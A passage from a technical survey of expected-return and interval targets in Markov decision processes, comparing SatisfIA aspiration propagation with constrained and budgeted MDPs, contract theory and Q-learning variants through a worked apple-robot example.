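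*Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* therefore replaces the recursion with learning. Bäuerle and Vasileiadis (2026), in *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind*, reserve the name for problems in which the agent steers the distribution of its return towards a prescribed one. The prescribed distribution might be an investor's preferred balance of risk and return, or the results of a competitor whose actions nobody can observe. A neural network receives the state, the reward so far, the time and a random number, and outputs an action. The algorithm simulates many episodes and adjusts the network to reduce the loss

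$$\int\bigl|\varphi^{*}(u)-\mathbb{E}\,[e^{iuR}]\bigr|^2\,w(u)\,du,$$

where $R$ is the return and $w$ is a weight. The expression $\mathbb{E}[e^{iuR}]$ is the characteristic function, which determines a distribution completely, and $\varphi^{*}$ is the characteristic function of the target. The loss is 0 only if the two agree wherever the weight is positive.

One test has ten steps and a state that drifts with random noise. The reward is minus half the sum of the squared state and the squared action. Bäuerle and Vasileiadis generated the target distribution with a simple deterministic rule, an action of $-0.5$ times the state, so they knew it was reachable. In ten training runs, the Wasserstein distance between the learned and target distributions was between 0.0011 and 0.0015. This distance is the smallest average shift in outcomes that turns one distribution into the other, and the two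 averages can differ by no more than this amount. The reference rule has an expected return of about $-0.072$, so the learned average was off by at most about 2 percent. Algorithm 1 with a correct model avoids even this small error.

The paper's theorem is also weaker than the one for Algorithm 1. It covers smooth dynamics and rewards and shows that the average squared gradient of the loss tends to zero with more iterations and more simulated episodes. The network then approaches a stationary point, where small adjustments no longer improve the match. Because the loss is not convex, this point may be far from the best match. The proof also doesn't cover the activation function that Bäuerle and Vasileiadis chose for the test networks because it worked better in practice.

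Different behaviours can produce exactly the target expected return. The ten runs ended with different distributions over actions, all clearly different from the deterministic policy used to set the target. The apple robot can also get three apples with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise in different ways. It can mix staying home and walking, or it can walk on half of all days, take public transport on the other half and always buy one pack.

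*Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) sets a target for the distribution of states instead of the return. The policy takes the distribution of states as its input, and the cost at each step can be the dissimilarity between that distribution and the desired one. This suits goals such as keeping a temperature near 14 °C throughout, not only at the end.

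All of these methods minimize a distance, so the worry that the agent will strain toward its target applies again when the target distribution is out of reach. For example, a household can't get two or three apples with equal probability from a market that sells only packs of three. The agent would push its distribution as close to the request as it could, and a more capable agent would find more ways to get closer. A whole distribution has no feasibility interval that the agent could check in advance. The minimum of the loss shows whether an exact match exists, but if a learning algorithm stops at a positive loss, either the target is unreachable or the training has got stuck, and the loss alone doesn't show which.

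## Targets given as an interval

A target interval is less demanding than an exact expected return, which is itself less demanding than a target distribution. If the household asks the apple robot for 2 to 3 apples, any expected return in that range is acceptable. Heitzig (2024) introduces interval targets in *Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals*, the third post of the SatisfIA sequence, and Dima and colleagues build their algorithm on them.

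### More policies to choose from

Heitzig argues that a policy has to be very precise to hit a number exactly, which makes it special and potentially dangerous. In almost all real tasks, a little leeway would make no difference to the user and would greatly increase the number of suitable policies. If one draws the robot's probabilities at home and at the market uniformly at random, the resulting policy has zero probability of averaging exactly 2.5 apples, but about a 35 percent chance of averaging between 2 and 3.

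A designer could also provide leeway by dropping the constraint and making the agent favour averages near 2.5. Heitzig compares this choice to choosing an estimator in statistics, where some people accept a bias to get the smallest typical error and others insist on a correct average. He thinks a soft preference may be acceptable for some tasks, but unlike an interval, it gives no guarantee about the average.

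An interval can also make a request feasible when the exact target is not. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer suggest that the household could add "give or take 2" to its standing rule of asking for $26-x$ apples. With 19 apples in stock, the household would ask for exactly 7 under the original rule, but the market sells only 6. With the interval, it asks for 5 to 9, so the robot can aim for an average between 5 and 6.

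### One step with an interval

The state-aspiration is now an interval, and so is each action-aspiration. In the method of Dima and colleagues, the agent first picks a free action from all those available. It then moves the target interval by the smallest distance that brings it inside the action's feasibility interval. If the target is too wide to fit, the agent also shrinks it until it does. For the robot at home with a target of [2, 3], this gives the following action-aspirations:

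| Action | Feasibility interval | Action-aspiration |
|---|---|---|
| Walk ($a$) | [3, 6] | [3, 4] |
| Public transport ($b$) | [2, 4] | [2, 3] |
| Stay home ($c$) | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |

If the free action's interval lies inside the target, the agent takes that action with probability 1. Otherwise it needs a counteracting action from the other side of the target. If the free action lies too high, the agent can counteract it with any action that has at least one feasible value at or below the centre of the target.

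Suppose the free action is walking and the counteracting action is staying home. If the robot walks with probability $p_0$, it averages between $3p_0$ and $4p_0$ apples, depending on what it does at the market. Both numbers must lie in [2, 3], so $p_0$ must lie between 2/3 and 3/4. The agent gives the free action the highest probability allowed, so the robot walks with probability 3/4.

In general, let $u$ be the upper end of the target, $u_0$ the upper end of the free action's interval and $u_1$ that of the counteracting action's interval. If the free action lies too high, its highest possible probability is

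$$p_0=\frac{u-u_1}{u_0-u_1}.$$

This puts the upper end of the mixture at $u$. Neither action's interval is wider than the target, so the mixture isn't either, and its lower end also falls within the target. If the free action lies too low, the same formula applies to the lower ends.

The limit on the width is necessary. If the robot gave walking its whole feasibility interval, [3, 6], and walked with probability 5/9 to centre the mixture at 2.5, its average could be anywhere from 1.67 to 3.33 apples.

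Heitzig's earlier version has no free action. The agent picks one action whose interval midpoint is at or below the target's midpoint and another whose midpoint is at or above it, then applies the mixing formula for single numbers to the midpoints. Staying home and walking have midpoints 0 and 3.5, so the robot walks with probability $2.5/3.5=5/7$. This choice is also valid, since 5/7 lies between 2/3 and 3/4. Dima and colleagues use the upper limit because they want the agent's behaviour to depend as much as possible on the free choice, which is where a designer can add safety criteria.

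The probability of taking the freely chosen action also depends on the counteracting action. If the robot draws public transport to counteract walking, the formula gives $p_0=(3-3)/(4-3)=0$. Public transport may average up to 3 apples, so any chance of walking, which may average 4, could push the average above the target. The robot then always takes public transport, even though it freely chose to walk.

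### Passing the interval on

After acting, the agent needs an interval for the next state. Suppose the robot takes public transport with an action-aspiration of [2, 3]. Dima and colleagues rescale only the centre, 2.5, which becomes 3.75 at the market, just as a point target would. The new interval keeps the old width of 1, which makes it [3.25, 4.25]. If the market has closed, the only feasible value is 0, and the interval shrinks to that point. Averaging the two outcomes gives

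$$\tfrac23\,[3.25,\,4.25]+\tfrac13\,[0,\,0]\approx[2.17,\,2.83],$$

which lies inside the target of [2, 3].

Heitzig rescales both ends. The lower end of [2, 3] is at the bottom of the action's interval and the upper end is halfway along it, so the robot's target at the market becomes [3, 4.5]. The average over both outcomes is then exactly [2, 3]. The robot can buy two packs on up to half of its visits to the market, while keeping the width constant limits it to between 1/12 and 5/12 of them. On days when the market has closed, the robot has no choices left and can't use any leeway. Rescaling both ends adds that unused leeway to the days when the market is open.

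Dima and colleagues have a reason for the more wasteful rule. With several quantities, such as apples and money, the interval becomes a convex set. *Outlook*, another post in the sequence, proposes rescaling the whole set, but this generally lets the average fall outside the target. The problem doesn't arise with a single quantity, so a designer who only cares about apples should prefer to rescale both ends.

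In a supplement, Dima and colleagues also describe a variant that cuts off the part of an interval that doesn't fit, instead of shrinking the whole interval. For example, if the new centre is 0.5, the old width is 2 and the next state's feasibility interval is [0, 2], the interval to fit is [−0.5, 1.5]. Shrinking it around its centre gives [0, 1], while cutting it gives [0, 1.5]. Cutting never leaves less room than shrinking. Dima and colleagues expect cutting to take more computation because it complicates the shape of the set at every step, but this doesn't happen with intervals, since a cut interval is still an interval.

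Heitzig guarantees that the expected return lies within the starting target interval if the world model predicts transitions correctly and that interval lies within the starting state's feasibility interval. The proof uses the same backward induction as for single-number targets, but shows that the expected return lies in the target interval instead of equalling the target. It requires that the average of the reward plus the next state's interval lie inside the action's interval, and that the average of the actions' intervals, weighted by the actions' probabilities, lie inside the state's interval. The rules of Dima and colleagues also meet both conditions.

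### Freedom now or later

The agent may also make its intervals narrower than necessary. This raises the probability of the free action, but it leaves fewer options for later steps. Let $r$ be the factor by which the agent shrinks the target's width before fitting it into an action's feasibility interval. For the robot with a target of [2, 3] and walking as its free action, the effect is as follows:

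| Factor $r$ | Interval after walking | Highest probability of walking, against staying home | Highest probability of walking, against public transport | Highest probability of two packs at the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [3, 4] | 3/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | [3, 3.5] | 6/7 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 0 | [3, 3] | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the robot can walk every day because an average of exactly 3 apples is acceptable, but it must always buy a single pack. In the first row, it can sometimes buy two packs, but if staying home is the counteracting action, it has to stay home on at least a quarter of days. With that counteracting action, the probability of walking times the highest average allowed at the market is 3 apples in every row, which is the upper end of the target, so allowing a higher average at the market means walking less often.

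With a target of exactly 2.5, the robot has less freedom than in the last row, because it walks with probability at most 5/6 and always buys one pack when it does. But in the first row, at full width, the robot is less likely to walk when the alternative is staying home than it is under the exact target. A wider target therefore doesn't automatically give the agent more freedom at the current step.

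Dima and colleagues propose a shrinking schedule to spread the freedom over the episode. With one quantity, the agent shrinks the interval to at most

$$r_{\max}=1-\frac1T$$

of its width, where $T$ is the number of steps remaining. In a ten-step task with a target 5 apples wide, the first factor is 9/10 and leaves a width of 4.5. The second is 8/9 and leaves 4. If nothing else shrinks the interval, it loses half an apple of width at every step and ends as a single point.

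The robot is at home with two steps left, so the schedule gives the middle row of the table. If it walks, it arrives at the market with a target of [3, 3.5] and one step left, so the factor is 0 and each purchase has a single value, 3 for one pack and 6 for two. If its free action is to buy one pack, it always buys one. If its free action is to buy two, it buys two with probability 1/6 and one otherwise.

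A schedule that depends only on the number of steps doesn't account for how much each decision matters. For the robot, the choice of transport may matter more than the number of packs, and then it would be better to use up all the leeway at home. If a task's riskiest decisions come at the end, it would be better to save the leeway for them. The schedule can also waste leeway. Public transport already fits the target of [2, 3], so the robot can take it with certainty without any shrinking, but the schedule still narrows its interval to [2.25, 2.75]. Shrinking the interval only when the free action would otherwise get a probability below 1 would avoid this.

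Dima and colleagues illustrate the schedule with a video of one episode on their five-by-five grid, where the agent collects two quantities that depend on the squares it enters. The target shrank smoothly to a point, which was still inside the original target set when added to what the agent had already collected. The guarantee covers only the average, so random choices can take a single episode outside the target. One run without a comparison can't show how often the schedule keeps an episode inside the target.

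Leeway can also protect against errors in the world model. Suppose a household accepts any average from 1.8 to 3.2 apples, and public transport actually reaches the market only half the time. A robot that plans for 2.5 apples then averages 1.875, which is still acceptable. If it plans for 2, which is also acceptable under the model, it averages 1.5, which is too few. A designer who doubts the model should therefore give the agent a narrower interval than the household would accept, although this leaves the agent less freedom.

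### Minimum requirements

A request for at least 2 apples on average corresponds to the interval [2, 6], because 6 is the highest average the robot can reach. An agent given such a target starts out as a satisficer. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) likewise describes satisficing, an idea of the economist Herbert Simon, as aiming for a range of acceptable outcomes instead of a single point.

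The agent can stop being a satisficer as its target interval shrinks. Suppose the robot takes public transport. The target of [2, 6] is too wide for the action's feasibility interval, so it shrinks to [2, 4]. The centre of this interval is 3, which rescales to 4.5 at the market, and keeping the width of 2 gives a target of [3.5, 5.5]. The robot can then buy two packs with probability at most 5/6, since doing so every time would average 6. Dima and colleagues explain that this can happen when the next state's feasibility interval is wider than the action's, as it is here. They conclude that their agent avoids maximization in more situations than a satisficer would.

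This depends on how the agent passes the target on. If the robot walks instead and doesn't use the schedule, its target at the market is [3, 6], so it may buy two packs every time. With the schedule, its target after walking is [3, 5], which limits the probability of two packs to 2/3. If the agent rescales both ends, an upper end at the maximum stays there, and the agent remains a satisficer throughout. Dima and colleagues liken this variant to quantilization, because every feasible average above the threshold can keep a positive probability.

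If the household asks for "at least 5.9 apples", the interval is so narrow that the robot has to behave almost like a maximizer from the start.

An agent with a modest target can still hand the task to a maximizer. Suppose the robot could send another machine that always brings back six apples. With a target of [2, 6], it may do this every day, because 6 lies inside the target. This is close to Armstrong's satisficer that rewrites itself as a maximizer, and shrinking the interval doesn't prevent it, because that affects only later steps. With a target of [2, 3], the robot could still send the machine on half of all days and stay home on the others, for an average of three apples. The criteria for choosing the free action would have to rule out this kind of delegation.

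Minimum requirements can also apply to the probability of an event, in which case the lower end of the interval is the lowest acceptable probability. Suppose the household wants the robot to bring home some apples on at least 80 percent of days, so the target is [0.8, 1]. Walking succeeds with probability 1, public transport with probability 2/3 and staying home never. If public transport is the free action and walking the counteracting one, the lower ends give

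$$p_0=\frac{1-0.8}{1-\tfrac23}=0.6.$$

The robot can take public transport on 60 percent of days and walk on the rest, whereas an agent that maximized its chance of success would walk every day. If the household insisted on a success probability of 1, the interval would shrink to a single point and the robot would also have to walk every day.

For an undesirable event, the household sets an upper limit instead, such as [0, 0.1] for the probability of coming home with nothing. Dima and colleagues also allow limits on several events, which may overlap or depend on one another, as long as a single policy can meet all the limits.

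## Other exact methods in constrained MDPs, games and contract theory

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a limit on some expected total, such as money spent or energy used. Operations researchers worked on such limits long before SatisfIA. Their standard method finds a whole policy at once by linear programming, which optimizes a linear function under linear constraints. An expected-return target can be added as one more equation.

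### A linear program over visits

The variables are $x(s,a)$, the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ during an episode. They must satisfy

$$\sum_a x(s',a)=\mathbf 1[s'=s_0]+\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\quad\text{for every non-terminal } s',\qquad x(s,a)\ge 0.$$

In words, the agent acts in a state as often as it arrives there, and the start of the episode counts as an arrival. If $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward of an action, the target adds the equation

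$$\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)=e.$$

For the apple robot with a target of 2.5, the program has five variables and three equations:

$$x_a+x_b+x_c=1,\qquad x_1+x_2=x_a+\tfrac23x_b,\qquad 3x_1+6x_2=2.5.$$

Any solution gives a memoryless policy. In each state, the agent takes each action with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x(s,a')}.$$

For example, $x_b=1$, $x_1=\tfrac12$ and $x_2=\tfrac16$ solve the equations. The robot then always takes public transport and buys two packs on a quarter of its visits to the market. Memoryless policies are enough, because memory makes no additional averages reachable. Boutilier and Lu (2016) note in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that a constrained MDP always has an optimal memoryless policy, though it may have to randomize, and that linear programming finds it in polynomial time.

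Five variables and three equations leave two degrees of freedom. The designer can use them to optimize an objective, such as minimizing walking, or to add linear constraints, such as a minimum probability of bringing home any apples. The simplex method, a common way to solve linear programs, returns a solution with no more positive variables than equations. Each state the agent visits has one equation and needs at least one positive variable, and the target adds only one equation. The policy therefore randomizes in at most one state, and only between two actions, whereas Algorithm 1 may have to randomize at every step.

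The linear program can also return policies that Algorithm 1 never produces, such as the uniformly random one, and its result is a table of probabilities that a person can inspect. But it computes the policy for all states together, and a new target requires solving the program again. Algorithm 1 reuses its intervals for every target and makes decisions only in the states it reaches.

Target propagation also lets the agent choose its actions at the last moment. Suppose the linear program's solution is to take public transport, and in the morning a family member asks the robot not to take the bus. If the robot walks instead and keeps to its plan at the market, it averages 3.75 apples. A robot using Algorithm 1 pairs walking with staying home and still averages 2.5. The linear program's table of probabilities is also undefined for states that the plan never visits, because the formula gives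 0/0 there.

With discounting, the linear program also works when episodes never end. A factor $\gamma$ goes in front of the sum over arrivals, and $x(s,a)$ becomes a discounted number of visits. Discounting also rules out some false solutions. Suppose the model contains a stall that gives out an apple every day forever, but the robot can't get there from home. Without discounting, each day at the stall counts as the arrival for the next one, so the equations allow 2.5 days at the stall while the robot stays at home. With $\gamma=0.9$, the number of visits to the stall must equal 0.9 times itself, so it must be 0.

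For processes that run forever without discounting, the variables of the linear program can be shares of time that add up to 1. *Weakly Coupled Constrained Markov Decision Processes in Borel Spaces*, by Gagrani and Nayyar, uses a linear program over such shares for several agents whose long-run average costs must stay below a threshold.

### Expanding a target value

In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) pass on targets much as SatisfIA does, but for a different purpose. Their agent maximizes its expected discounted reward. Whenever it reaches a state $s$, whatever happened before, its expected discounted future cost must also stay within a limit $\theta(s)$. An ordinary constrained MDP limits the expected cost only from the start, so a robot could make up for a high risk of collision in a crowded passage by being very safe elsewhere.

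The agent's target is a pair $\mathbf v$, made up of an expected reward and an expected cost. In state $s$, it expands this pair into probabilities $\bar\pi(a)$ for its actions and an onward target $\mathbf w(a,s')$ for each action and next state, such that

$$\mathbf v=\sum_a\bar\pi(a)\Bigl(\mathbf x(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathbf w(a,s')\Bigr),$$

where $\mathbf x(s,a)$ is the pair of immediate reward and cost. It draws an action, observes the next state, and takes the matching $\mathbf w(a,s')$ as its new target. The equation is the consistency condition for two quantities at once, and aspiration rescaling is one way to choose the onward targets for a single quantity. Gan and Mandal's agent chooses them by solving a small linear program at each step. It must hit both numbers in its target exactly, while $\theta(s)$ is only an upper limit on the cost.

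The agent stores only its current target, and in one of their examples this is enough memory to beat every memoryless policy. The process starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability and moves to $s_3$, where action $b$ yields a reward of 1 at a cost of 1 and action $a$ yields no reward at no cost. The limit on expected cost is 0 from $s_1$ and 1 from $s_2$ and $s_3$. A memoryless policy can't take $b$ in $s_3$ with positive probability, because the expected cost from $s_1$ would then be positive, so every feasible memoryless policy earns 0. An agent with a target arrives in $s_3$ with the target $(0,0)$ from $s_1$ and $(1,1)$ from $s_2$. It takes $b$ only after $s_2$ and earns $\gamma/2$ on average.

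Memory matters here because the limit applies separately to each history. It also makes the problem easier to solve. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Their proof builds an MDP in which the policy's choices in shared states set the variables of a logical formula to true or false, so a good policy would solve the formula. An agent that remembers its target can choose differently each time it reaches a shared state.

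### Achievable value sets

To expand a target, the agent must know which onward targets it can reach. Gan and Mandal define the achievable value set of a state, the counterpart of the feasibility interval, as all pairs of expected reward and cost that some feasible policy produces from there. They compute it by value-set iteration, which starts with a guess for the set in each state and repeatedly applies an operator $\Phi$. For each state, $\Phi$ returns every pair within the cost limit that the agent can build from an action distribution and onward pairs in the current sets.

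The usual Bellman operator is a contraction: each application shrinks the distance between any two guesses by at least the factor $\gamma$, so repeated application converges to the same answer from any start. $\Phi$ need not be a contraction because the limit can turn a tiny difference into a large one. Suppose a machine costs 1 a day forever, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the limit is 10. From an onward cost of 10, $\Phi$ gives $1+0.9\cdot10=10$, which is allowed. From 10.01 it gives 10.009, which exceeds the limit, so the set becomes empty. $\Phi$ also has more than one fixed point, because if the set is empty in every state, it stays empty even when feasible policies exist.

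Gan and Mandal rely on a weaker property, that enlarging the input set never removes pairs from the output set. They scale rewards and costs to lie between −1 and 1 and start from a square that contains every possible pair. Each application of $\Phi$ can then only remove pairs, and it never removes an achievable one. Every pair that remains in the limit can be expanded repeatedly into pairs that also remain, so the agent can achieve it.

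An exact description of the sets can become exponentially long, so Gan and Mandal round them outward to a grid with spacing $\xi=(1-\gamma)\min\{\epsilon,\delta/2\}$. Every pass that changes anything removes at least one grid point, so the procedure stops. The resulting policy earns an expected reward within $\epsilon$ of the best feasible one and exceeds each cost limit by at most $\delta$. For a fixed $\gamma$, the running time is polynomial in the problem size, $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

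Rounding adds some pairs that the agent can't quite achieve. If the agent expanded these exactly, its targets could drift outward without bound, so it keeps every target inside the rounded sets and accepts an error of up to $\xi$ per step. With discounting, these errors add up to at most $\epsilon$.

A polynomial-time method can still be slow. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.2$, the grid has about four million points per state, and the basic method solves a linear program at each point in every pass. Gan and Mandal's code searches only for the corners of the sets. They report results for only one problem, with 4 states and 5 actions, where the code converged after 37 iterations. That problem is too small to show how the method scales. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of cost types. An agent with a single expected-return target doesn't need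 a grid, because its set is an interval defined by its two ends. With discounting, each end comes from an ordinary Bellman operator, which is a contraction, so repeated sweeps converge to both ends even in a model with loops.

### Exact targets without a last step

The exactness proof for Algorithm 1 works backward from the end of the episode. Gan and Mandal's processes never end, so they need another argument. Let $J_t$ be the expected return that the agent really produces from step $t$ on, and $E_t$ its target at that step. If the targets are consistent, the immediate rewards cancel, and the miss at one step is $\gamma$ times the average miss at the next. After $T$ steps, this gives

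$$|J_0-E_0|\le\gamma^T\max|J_T-E_T|.$$

If all targets lie in bounded sets, the maximum is bounded, so the right-hand side goes to 0 as $T$ grows and the miss must be 0. The same argument covers Algorithm 1 with discounting, since its targets are consistent and stay inside the feasibility intervals. The argument fails for the hard update. An agent that is 5 short and receives nothing has a target of $5/\gamma^T$ after $T$ steps, and $\gamma^T$ times that target is still 5.

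This also settles the case of the robot that can put off its shopping for as many days as it likes. Suppose a trip yields 3 to 6 apples and $\gamma=0.9$ per day. Waiting one day has the feasibility interval $[0,5.4]$, because the best trip then starts a day late. Each day of waiting divides the target by 0.9, so a target of 2.5 grows to about 5.81 after eight days. This is above 5.4, so the robot has to go. Without discounting, the target would stay at 2.5 and the robot could wait forever.

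The household may not like getting nearly six apples after eight days when it wanted 2.5. Only the discounted average is exact. If late apples are worth as much as early ones, the designer can add the date to the state and set a last day for shopping, which makes the model acyclic again.

### Promised utility

Economists have used the same recursion since the 1980s to describe long-term contracts. Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, study an owner who employs a worker for an unlimited time. Output is random and depends on the worker's effort, which the owner can't see. The owner could base each payment on the entire history of outputs, but Spear and Srivastava show that one number can replace this history. This number is the discounted utility the worker can expect from now on, which economists call promised utility.

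Four functions of the promise $w$ describe the contract, as Lambert, in slides on *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, sets out. They are the worker's effort $a(w)$, the payment $I(w,y)$ after output $y$, the next promise $U(w,y)$, and the owner's expected profit $V(w)$. They must satisfy the promise-keeping condition

$$w=\mathbb E_y\bigl[H(a(w),I(w,y))+\beta\,U(w,y)\bigr],$$

where $H$ is the worker's utility in the current period and $\beta$ the discount factor. This is Dumas's consistency condition with utility in place of reward. The contract must give the worker at least some minimum at the start, which is only a lower limit, but from then on it has to deliver each promise exactly.

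Unlike SatisfIA, the owner chooses the next promises to satisfy a second condition, that the worker has no reason to choose another level of effort. Under the assumptions in Lambert's slides, both the payment and the next promise therefore rise with output. Suppose $\beta=0.9$, the promise is 20, and good and bad output are equally likely. The owner could give the worker a current utility of 3 and a promise of 21 after good output, and a current utility of 1 and a promise of 19 after bad output. The average is $\tfrac12(3+18.9)+\tfrac12(1+17.1)=20$, so the owner keeps the promise. A hard update would lower the promise to about 18.9 after good output and raise it to about 21.1 after bad output, which would cancel the reward for effort. Promise-keeping alone allows both updates because it fixes only the average.

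Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) applied the same idea to repeated games in which the players see only noisy signals of one another's actions. Their recursion works with the set of all payoff combinations that an equilibrium can produce. Each combination is made up of today's payoffs and promised future payoffs, which must come from the same set.

### Value sets in games

In a stochastic game, several players act in the same MDP and each collects rewards. One value per state is generally not enough to solve such games, because what a player is willing to do now depends on what the others will do later. Researchers therefore replaced the value function with an achievable set (MacDermed, Narayan and colleagues, *Quick Polytope Approximation of all Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games*). Murray and Gordon introduced a Bellman equation for such sets in 2007, but their exact algorithm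 is intractable. Dermed and Isbell (*Solving Stochastic Games*, 2009) extended this work to an approximation whose running time is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the relative error. Their tests took orders of magnitude less computation than the theory predicts.

Gan and Mandal adapted their algorithm from a 2025 paper by Gan and Majumdar, which uses value-set iteration to compute correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, a mediator recommends actions, and each player expects at least as much from following the recommendation as from deviating. This incentive condition is a limit that applies after every history, like Gan and Mandal's cost limits. The mediator carries forward a list of expected payoffs, one for each player, which later play must deliver exactly.

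### Budgets as upper limits

In a budgeted MDP, the agent carries forward an allowance for its expected spending. Boutilier and Lu introduced the model for advertising, where each customer is an MDP and each advertisement costs money. The agent maximizes profit and must not spend more than $b$ on average. If an advertisement costs $c$, the budgets $b_j$ that it assigns to the possible next states must satisfy

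$$c+\sum_j p_j\,b_j\le b,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of state $j$. This is the consistency condition with an inequality. A budget can therefore be too small for a state but never too large, because the agent can leave money unspent.

If the budget lies between two useful levels $b_k$ and $b_{k+1}$, the agent plans to spend $b_{k+1}$ with probability $(b-b_k)/(b_{k+1}-b_k)$ and $b_k$ otherwise. This is the mixing formula of Algorithm 1. But because the agent also maximizes profit, it needs a curve in each state that gives the best profit for every possible budget. For a model with 15 states and 50 steps, the exact curves had an average of 3,066 straight segments per state and took 1,055 seconds to compute. Simplifying the curves in the first 45 passes cut the time to 29 seconds, with a maximum error of 0.21.

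Boutilier and Lu also compared their method with a hard update. In the budgeted MDP, the agent may pass forward more than the customer's remaining money. With the hard update, it plans with that money alone. They simulated 1,000 customers in the 15-state model:

| Total budget | Value when passing on assigned budgets | Value with a hard update |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,210 | 4,106 |
| 2,000 | 10,905 | 4,429 |
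| 5,000 | 15,692 | 5,270 |
| 10,000 | 18,110 | 6,329 |

Passing on assigned budgets lets the agent spend heavily on customers who show interest and less on those who don't, but spending then varies widely between customers. With a budget of 10 per customer, average spending was 10.012, but the standard deviation was 15.24 and about a third of the customers cost more than 10. The total went over budget in 13 of 30 simulations, by as much as 11.7 percent.

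To avoid overspending, the agent can follow a rule like the household's standing rule: at every step, it subtracts its actual spending from the common pool and divides the rest among all customers again. In 100 simulations this never exceeded the budget, and the value was at most 5 percent below the first column. But in a model with about 452,000 states that Boutilier and Lu built from a real advertiser's contact data, sharing out the pool again lowered the value by about 10 percent, while the hard update did about as well as passing on assigned budgets. Boutilier and Lu attribute the small gap between the hard update and assigned budgets to customers whose behaviour depended little on the advertisements, so the advantage of assigned budgets in the small model may not carry over to other problems.

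*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) extends budgeted MDPs to endless discounted processes. The policy takes a state and a budget, which is an upper limit on expected cost, and outputs an action and the next budget. The next budget depends on the action, not on the state it leads to. That wouldn't work for the apple robot on public transport, whose next target has to be 3.75 at the market and 0 at home.

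Carrara and colleagues prove that their Bellman operator is never a contraction if the agent has at least two actions. This is because, when two actions have almost the same estimated cost, one just below the budget and one just above, a tiny change in the estimates can move the mixing probability from 0 to 1, which changes the estimated reward by the full difference between the two actions. The iteration still converged in their experiments. They conjecture that the operator is a contraction when the slope of the reward with respect to the cost is below $1/\gamma-1$. This is a strict condition, since for $\gamma=0.9$ the reward must rise by less than about 0.11 for each extra unit of cost.

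*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adds the remaining budget to the state and leaves the budget's update rule open. The new budget can depend on the old one, the action, and the states before and after the action, so the hard update is a special case. In some combinations of state and budget, every action's lowest achievable cost exceeds the budget, so the agent has no permitted action. To avoid these combinations, the agent needs only the lower end of each feasibility interval for the cost, while an agent with an exact target needs both ends.

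## Learning the value bounds, with tests in bandits and gridworlds

Algorithm 1 needs both ends of every feasibility interval to hit an exact target. A planning agent calculates them from its world model, but Heitzig, Dima and Fischer note that an agent could also learn them. Dumas tried something close to this during a final-year bachelor's internship in 2023, before the planning algorithm existed. The internship's web page, *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning*, lists a blog post, a report and the code as outputs.

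These were the first attempts to combine learned values with aspiration propagation, but earlier learning agents, such as decision transformers, had also targeted an average return. Dima and colleagues also cite a 2019 method by Miryoosefi and colleagues that learns a policy whose expected rewards lie in a given convex set.

Dumas started from Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values without a world model. The agent keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. When it takes $a$ in $s$, receives $r$ and lands in $s'$, it forms a new estimate $y$ from this one experience and moves the old one a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards it:

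$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\qquad Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\bigl(y-Q(s,a)\bigr).$$

The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability it explores by taking a random one. In a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network replaces the table. The algorithm stores past steps in a memory and trains the network on random batches from it. It computes $y$ using a second copy of the network, which it updates only occasionally.

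### Q-learning at a fixed relative position

Dumas's simplest algorithm replaces the maximum in $y$ with a value at a fixed relative position $\lambda$ between the lowest and the highest estimate:

$$y=r+\gamma\Bigl((1-\lambda)\min_{a'}Q(s',a')+\lambda\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Bigr).$$

With $\lambda=1$ this is ordinary Q-learning, and with $\lambda=0$ the agent learns to minimize expected return. In each state, the agent aims for the value a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from its lowest to its highest estimate. If an action has exactly this value, the agent takes it. Otherwise it mixes the two actions whose values are nearest above and below the target, using the mixing formula from Algorithm 1.

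Dumas reports that another intern proved that the estimates converge to a fixed table $Q^\lambda$ for every $\lambda$. The reason is much the same as for ordinary Q-learning. Suppose two tables differ by at most $d$ in every entry. Their minima in any state then differ by at most $d$, and so do their maxima and any mixture of the two. After discounting, the new tables differ by at most $\gamma d$, so repeated updates bring all tables together. As usual, the agent must keep trying every action, and $\alpha$ must shrink at a suitable rate. The argument does not cover neural networks.

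For the apple robot, the market is worth $3+3\lambda$ apples at a fixed $\lambda$, and the starting state is worth $\lambda(3+3\lambda)$. This is the same quadratic as for the robot that tosses a coin at every step to choose between maximizing and minimizing, so $\lambda\approx0.54$ again gives an average of 2.5. The behaviour is less extreme, though. Public transport, worth about 3.08, is the nearest action above 2.5, so the robot takes it on 81 percent of days and otherwise stays home.

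However, $\lambda$ alone does not determine the agent's expected return. In the two-state example showing that feasible targets need not be consistent, the expected return is $20\lambda^2$, because the agent applies $\lambda$ twice. More generally, suppose the agent must decide $n$ times in a row whether to go on or stop with nothing, and collects 20 if it always goes on. Its expected return is then $20\lambda^n$, although the feasibility interval is $[0,20]$ for every $n$.

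| Decisions in a row | Expected return at λ = 0.5 | λ needed for an expected return of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

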